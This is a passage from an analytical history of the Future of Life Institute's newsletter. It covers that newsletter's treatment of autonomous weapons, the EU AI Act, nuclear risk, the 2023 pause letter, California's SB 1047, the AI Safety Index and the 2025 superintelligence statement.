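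Jones (2021) reported in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* that more than 10 million people had watched the sequel by 21 December. The film had no visible effect on the negotiations. Jones wrote that government experts had met in Geneva at the start of the month and reached "no consensus of any kind", a franker account than the newsletter had given of the same talks at the end of 2018. He was less restrained about the weapons themselves, adding "in other words, uncontrollable" to a Russian company head's statement that a new way of controlling drones would make them more autonomous.

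FLI also campaigned through other people. In November, Germany's leading AI researchers published a letter in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* asking politicians to lead the regulation of these weapons. In the headline, Gilgallon openly credited FLI with having "orchestrated" the letter.

A year later the talks had still made no progress, but 70 states had called for international rules in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) therefore featured a proposal from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School that governments negotiate a separate treaty, as they had done for landmines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty would avoid the rule requiring every member's consent.

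### The first requests on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *FLI April 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) covered the proposal second, after improvements to FLI's website. Gilgallon explained that the Act would ban systems that posed a clear threat to people, such as those that manipulate behaviour, and set strict safety requirements for "high-risk" ones. She also wrote that the rules would apply across the EU if the European Parliament adopted them. In fact, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, also had to agree.

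By September the Act was the lead item. Eryk described three of FLI's ten recommendations:

- The EU should ban any AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions. The Commission's version covered only manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
- Companies should have to consider the effects of their systems on society, since a system can do damage without violating any one person's rights.
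- Regulators should assess all the risks of a system, not just those of a single use. Under the draft, an AI that graded students would face regulation, but the same AI would not if it recommended biased teaching materials.

The last of these led to FLI's main demand in 2022. In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Gilgallon reported that FLI wanted the Act to treat large language models such as GPT-3 as high-risk, so that developers would have to check them for biases and security flaws before selling them.

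FLI was also responding to a consultation on liability, the question of who pays when AI causes harm. Eryk asked whether a producer should escape responsibility if a self-learning system did damage 11 years after its release. Under the EU's existing law on defective products, a producer's liability ended after ten years. The summer issue gave FLI's number in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions.

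### 2022: nuclear war returns

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by August nuclear weapons led the newsletter again. Jones (2022), in *FLI August 2022 Newsletter*, announced that the Future of Life Award would go to eight people for discovering and publicising nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years, ruin harvests and cause a famine. The recipients were Carl Sagan, Paul Crutzen, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Alan Robock, Georgiy Stenchikov, John Birks and Jeannie Peterson. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AOS Alum Alan Robock Receives the 2022 Future of Life Award* (2022) confirms that each received $50,000.

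Jones called them "unsung heroes", which was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the prize. Sagan had been one of the best-known scientists in the world, and Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. FLI seems to have given the award as much for the subject as for the people, and Jones wrote that FLI hoped to draw attention back to the risk of nuclear war.

The newsletter overstated the science. A new study by Toon, Robock and others had estimated from simulations that a full-scale nuclear war could kill five billion people through famine. Jones described this as one of "the facts". A month later, though, Akhil announced at least $3 million in grants to improve forecasts of these effects, including how much material in cities would burn and how the smoke would change the climate. In one project abstract on the institute's website, probably from this programme, researchers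 propose comparing several crop models at different levels of soot and note that many uncertainties remain.

Akhil was open about the programme's political purpose. He wrote that the world needed "new science and advocacy" to compel policymakers to reduce the risk. He also wrote that the eight award winners had "ultimately convinced" Reagan and Gorbachev to end the nuclear arms race, but its end also depended on the Soviet economy, years of diplomacy and the two leaders' own views.

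The lead item in October was an open letter against nuclear escalation. The Future of Life Institute said that talk of nuclear strikes was becoming normal and that people were neglecting ways to calm the conflict without giving in to blackmail. The item did not mention Russia or Ukraine, although Russia's leaders had been making the threats.

The Future of Life Institute's *Open Letter Against Reckless Nuclear Escalation and Use* named the war but asked for condemnation of certain behaviour "by any party": first use of nuclear weapons or threats of it, escalation with little military benefit, and attempts to silence discussion of how to avoid nuclear war. Its examples of escalation ranged from atrocities to "misleading atrocity propaganda" and the destruction of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. This wording allowed people to sign without agreeing on who was to blame. The letter also asserted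 there were many ways to de-escalate without concessions but described none, so policymakers had little to act on. It has 998 signatories, far fewer than the 3,700 scientists who backed FLI's 2017 letter on a nuclear ban.

### General-purpose AI and the liability proposal

The October issue's second item was about the AI Act. The Commission's draft regulated AI mainly according to its use. A company that used a model to screen job applicants, for instance, would have to meet the high-risk requirements, while the developer of the underlying model might have no duties. In May 2022 the French government had proposed bringing general-purpose AI under the Act. FLI and nine other organisations now asked the European Parliament to give developers of general-purpose AI obligations that would apply before their systems went on sale.

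The Future of Life Institute wanted the law to divide duties according to each party's control, resources and abilities. It argued that a business that buys access to a model often cannot inspect or change it, whereas the developer can and usually has more money to spend on safety. The institute told readers that it had held this position since the first draft. Its 2021 recommendations support this claim in substance, although they referred to large language models and to risk assessments of whole systems.

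There was a reasonable case for the original approach. The same model can write birthday greetings or sort asylum claims, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Strict duties could also discourage people who publish models for free and have no lawyers to handle compliance. Akhil reported a warning from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that European rules on open-source AI might stifle innovation. He then gave the counterargument that companies might release models as open source to avoid regulation. Both concerns are plausible, and they support lighter rules for small open-source projects more than a full exemption for general-purpose AI.

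The Council adopted its version of the Act on 6 December 2022. It would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, but only after the Commission had worked out the details in a further legal act. Developers could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. FLI had therefore won the principle that developers should have duties, but it was still uncertain what those duties would be.

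FLI also pressed for changes to a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Directive on the Liability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the proposal as covering claims in which a victim must show that somebody was at fault. It included rules on disclosing evidence about high-risk systems and on when a court could presume a fact unless the defendant disproved it. In its November issue, FLI asked for a higher standard of liability for general-purpose AI and, for other systems, a presumption that the operator was at fault. It also wanted the directive to cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

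### The EU AI Act Newsletter

Risto Uuk, FLI's EU policy researcher, writes the separate EU AI Act Newsletter. In August 2022 Jones recommended it to readers as a twice-monthly roundup of legislative news and important analysis of the Act. It probably began after October 2021, when Gilgallon directed readers interested in the law to a new website but didn't mention a newsletter. FLI has kept it going long after the negotiations, and in August 2026, two years after the Act came into force, still advertised it as covering the "proposed" law.

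The main newsletter was poorly suited to following a long negotiation. Akhil gave the liability proposal a single line in September 2022, writing that the Commission had "issued its A.I. Liability Directive", as if it were already law. The November issue gave much more detail but organized it around FLI's own demands, under the question "What do we want?" FLI posted that issue three days after the Council adopted its version of the Act but did not mention the vote, probably because it had written the text earlier. The next issue in FLI's *Archives* is dated 1 March 2023.

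A twice-monthly newsletter on one law could keep up better, but its author was not neutral. In 2022 Uuk co-wrote an article arguing that the Act would last only if it regulated general-purpose AI. He also wrote a paper arguing that European companies were at a disadvantage in developing such systems, which would leave the EU dependent on American and Chinese ones. His position could have affected which analyses he included, though it does not make his summaries unreliable.

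### The lead items

The table covers 18 of the 34 issues that FLI posted from 2020 to 2022, arranged by the year each issue covers.

| Year | AI research and conferences | AI law and campaigns | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Other | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 18 |

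AI law was the lead item in two of these issues, summer 2021 and November 2022, and in none of the 23 from 2015 to 2019. By then the newsletter regularly covered policy, but mostly below the lead item. All three nuclear items come from the second half of 2022. The sample has no issues from the first half of that year, so the table cannot show how quickly FLI responded to the invasion of Ukraine. The figure for autonomous weapons in 2021 is slightly inflated because the special issue and the regular December issue both led with the same film.

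## 2023 to 2025: the pause letter and campaigns for AI law

### The Expo report

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark had signed a letter of intent, and his brother had contributed to the paper. Tegmark said publicly that FLI had discovered the paper's politics only during the checks it makes before paying a grant. He said FLI then withdrew the offer, before any journalist asked about it, and paid nothing.

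The newsletter did not cover the affair. FLI lists no issue between 9 December 2022 and 1 March 2023. The next issue, *Progress on Autonomous Weapons!* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), led with a conference in Costa Rica where 33 states had called for a treaty. None of the 15 issues posted from then until May 2024 mentions *Expo* or the withdrawn offer. FLI had answered the report elsewhere, so it was not hiding the matter, but the newsletter regularly announced grants and readers could have expected it to mention this one. It is unclear whether the affair caused the gap, since FLI had left a longer one in the winter of 2020.

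### 2023: the pause letter

FLI released the pause letter in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Akhil (2023) wrote in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* that societies needed time to adapt, and that a pause of at least six months would let people design safety standards, learn how to audit algorithms and create new institutions. FLI wanted AI labs to wait to train larger models until there were regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, ways to identify synthetic media, and liability for harm.

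Akhil left out the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly, so his readers would have taken the letter for a purely voluntary request. He also seemed to doubt that the labs would comply. In an item on the physicists who tried to prevent the atomic bombing of Japan, he asked how likely a pause was when labs faced commercial and geopolitical pressure.

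The letter had over 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Anyone could sign, so Akhil was accurate in calling the signatories "concerned individuals". By December FLI was calling them "30,000+ experts, researchers, leaders, and more". FLI had similarly changed its description of the 5,000 signatories of the Asilomar Principles, from "leading scientists, activists, and academics" in the February issue to "leading scientists" a month later.

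Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. They replied that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary future minds, while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws to make companies open and accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger.

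Tegmark responded in the press that people should take both present and future risks seriously. He added that citing a paper implied its authors' support only for the sentence citing it. This addressed the complaint about the citation but not the one about emphasis. Akhil's summary handled emphasis better because he listed bias, disinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage before he discussed AGI.

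Neither his issue nor the next one mentioned these critics. Jones's *Don't Look Up!* (2023) mentioned "debate" but described only responses that FLI could welcome, such as a call by twelve members of the European Parliament for a global summit and special rules on foundation models (large general-purpose models). FLI was more candid in July. *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) reported that after Tegmark and Bengio argued in a debate that AI was an existential threat, the share of the audience who agreed fell from 67% to 64%. FLI added that the voting app had failed and that the organisers had collected the final votes by email.

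In October, FLI acknowledged that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between companies had intensified. FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* nevertheless credited the letter with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the immediate battle but might be winning a longer one, because the debate had deepened public unease.

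The letter's effect is hard to isolate because ChatGPT had been available for four months when FLI published the letter, and other warnings soon followed. *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (Jones, 2023) reported that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had warned about AI, and that the Center for AI Safety had published a statement comparing the risk from AI with that of nuclear war. These events probably reinforced one another.

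When the proposed pause period ended, Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark about his "real goal" in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, and Tegmark told *MIT Technology Review* that he had wanted to make it acceptable to talk about fears of AI. The letter did much better at that than at bringing about an actual pause, which the March issue had asked readers to support.

### Bletchley and licensing

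The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. FLI wanted governments to agree that the risks were urgent and to commit to binding law. It advised the organisers to cover both existential threats and current problems, not to let technology companies write the rules, and not to turn the meeting into a contest between the West and China. FLI noted that Britain had invited China "as encouraged by FLI", though this doesn't show that Britain did so because of FLI's advice.

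The next issue, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, came out on the summit's first day. It led with a list of recent developments, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a voluntary code from the G7 countries and Tallinn's appointment to a UN advisory body. It was too early for this issue to report the summit's outcome, but the two December issues didn't report it either. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. This was close to the common understanding FLI had asked for, yet the 4 December issue mentioned the summit only in connection with Tegmark's press quotes and a podcast.

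FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, also proposed a federal licensing system for AI in the United States, with tiered requirements and a new body to run it. They presented the proposal as a response to present harms as well as future threats, which partly met the objection that FLI cared only about future threats.

### The dispute over general-purpose AI

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023. Its version covered general-purpose AI, and Jones had told readers in May that this was in line with what FLI had sought since 2021. Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states.

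In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models. They preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and let model developers follow codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and worried that strict rules would hold European developers back. FLI replied that without binding rules on the models, the costs and legal risks would fall on smaller businesses that used them.

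The Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* (2023) attributed the three governments' position to "two years of intense lobbying by major American tech companies", along with French and German ones. Companies did lobby, but so did FLI, and a government can want a domestic AI industry without being lobbied. The issue also said that the three countries wanted to "exempt" the models from regulation, but did not mention the proposed codes. A joint letter that FLI signed, Avaaz's *Human Rights in the AI Act*, described the disagreement better by asking negotiators to reject the idea that "self-administered voluntary codes of conduct" would be enough.

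Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 9 December, after extending the talks by a day, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023). Under the final Act, all developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, and most must also document how their models work. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

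The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) opened with the deal on the EU AI Act and called it "a major step forward". FLI had won binding duties for developers, but in 2021 it had asked for the law to class large language models as high-risk. The final Act instead gave general-purpose models separate and mostly lighter rules.

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. The newsletter's issue of that day, *New $4 million grants program!*, mentioned this only in one line of its opening list of contents. The lead item was about grants for work to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

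### 2024: from companies to lawmakers

A year after the pause letter, FLI had largely given up on voluntary restraint. Its *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) linked to an essay by Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, and quoted the argument that "safety and responsibility will have to be imposed from the outside". FLI had asked companies to sign a pledge on autonomous weapons in 2018 and to pause in 2023, but now it was addressing lawmakers.

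One Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaign opposed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. FLI's *The Year of Fake* (2024) gave two recent examples: calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated Biden's voice, and sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. FLI wanted a ban on making and sharing deepfakes without consent, and liability for the companies that make or supply the software. When Britain moved to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes, FLI replied that such a law would be hard to enforce. A regulator can more easily find a few software companies than thousands of anonymous users.

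Campaigning against deepfakes brought FLI new allies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes* named the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's organisations among the campaign's members, and the National Organization for Women joined later. Few of these groups were particularly interested in superintelligence, but like FLI, they wanted developers to be responsible for what their products did. A US law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and required websites to remove them, but it did not make the developers of AI models liable.

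The second AI summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May, and FLI headlined its next issue "Notes on the AI Seoul Summit". Sixteen companies made promises at the summit, which were again voluntary. They said they would publish plans for measuring severe risks and state when a risk would be too great for them to develop or release a model.

### California's SB 1047

Three of the newsletter's headlines in 2024 were about SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

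FLI first described the bill in March as requiring companies "to submit new AI models for safety testing before release". This made the bill sound stricter than it was, since developers would have done the testing themselves. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, summarised most of its requirements in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

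The bill passed the legislature in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it gave too little weight to whether people used a model in risky situations. His objection has some merit, because the cost of training is only a rough guide to danger. Supporters could reply that new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the most expensive models, and that a cost threshold spares small companies.

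FLI titled its issue on the veto *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, its most openly partisan title in these years. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) said that the companies' lobbying had only one reasonable interpretation, that they wanted to be "accountable to no one". But the bill's opponents also included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047*, Friedland (2024) reported that OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and that Newsom had signed several narrower AI bills, including one requiring companies to disclose information about their training data.

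By the end of the year, FLI was listing SB 1047 among its "greatest hits". The Future of Life Institute's *2024 in Review* (2024) praised the bill's "incredible levels of bipartisan support" and predicted that a similar effort would succeed, but did not mention the veto. The prediction proved partly right in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lacks SB 1047's broader duty to prevent harm.

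### The AI Safety Index

For the first AI Safety Index, FLI's staff collected evidence on 42 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to companies. Seven experts then graded six companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling AGI. FLI averaged the experts' scores to give each company an overall grade.

The December issue reported that the panel had found every company's plans for controlling AGI inadequate. It described the grades as "not great" but did not print them, so readers had to open the report to see how far apart the best and worst companies were. FLI updated the index in July and December 2025, and the headline of its 1 August 2025 newsletter mentioned the July edition.

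| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- |

Most grades rose, but FLI changed the indicators and some of the reviewers between editions. Zhipu's grade fell and recovered within a year, which may reflect these changes as much as the company's behaviour. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm.

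FLI called the index's first panel independent. The reviewers did not work for the companies they graded, but some had close ties to FLI. Stuart Russell was a long-standing adviser, and Sneha Revanur had founded Encode Justice, FLI's partner in the licensing letter. The companies' low marks for existential safety partly reflect the reviewers' and FLI's existing view that nobody yet knows how to control AGI. The index is more useful for comparing what companies have published and promised.

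### 2025: Paris and the state laws

FLI spent about a year preparing for the third summit, in Paris. It advertised for a representative in February 2024, when it still called the event the "French AI Safety Summit". France held it on 10 and 11 February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, with more emphasis on investment and innovation. FLI had asked governments to agree on the science of AI risks, cooperate internationally and set strong standards. The summit's final statement contained no binding safety commitments, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

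In the 5 March newsletter, FLI put its notes on the summit below an announcement of PERCEY, its "AI awareness companion", even though it had covered the summit in a dedicated newsletter.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. FLI opposed this ban on enforcement, and its case was strong because Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

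FLI's headline two days later was "Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation". This was slightly misleading because the ban would have applied only to states, though in practice the states were doing most of the regulating. By 1 December the headline was "Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws… Again…", as supporters tried to revive the ban through a defence bill. Congress left it out of the bill, but later that month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

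### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Hinton signed, as did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. FLI reported over 65,000 signatures in its headline of 1 November. The total later passed 120,000, roughly four times that of the pause letter.

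The new statement replaced the pause letter's minimum length and technical threshold with two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. This made it harder to dismiss as a short delay, and it left companies free to keep improving AI that fell short of superintelligence. But the statement did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or how a regulator could tell that a company was approaching superintelligence, all of which a law would have to define.

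### The lead items

Only one of the 35 issues posted in these three years has a headline about nuclear weapons, and two have headlines about autonomous weapons. Nuclear weapons get slightly more space in the contents than in the headlines. *Hollywood Talks AI* takes its title from the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023, but leads with "Artificial Escalation", a short film in which the United States and China put AI into their nuclear command systems and lose control of a crisis. The February 2024 issue has a headline about deepfakes but leads with the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. The table counts this as "other" because the clock also covers AI, climate change and biology.

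The table covers all eleven issues from 2023 and eight of the twelve from 2024.

| Year | AI research and conferences | AI law and campaigns | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons | Other | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 |

Seven of the eleven issues in 2023 led with AI law or campaigns, compared with two of the 41 issues sampled from 2015 to 2022. Three of the seven led with the pause letter and another three with the AI Act. For 2025, only the headlines can be compared. Six of the twelve are about AI law or the superintelligence statement, and none is about weapons.

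The newsletter still covered nuclear weapons, but mostly as history. From May 2023 to February 2024, all eight of its history items were about nuclear bombs or false alarms. FLI used several of them to argue about AI. After retelling Petrov's story in October 2023, for example, it wrote that decisions like his must stay under human control.
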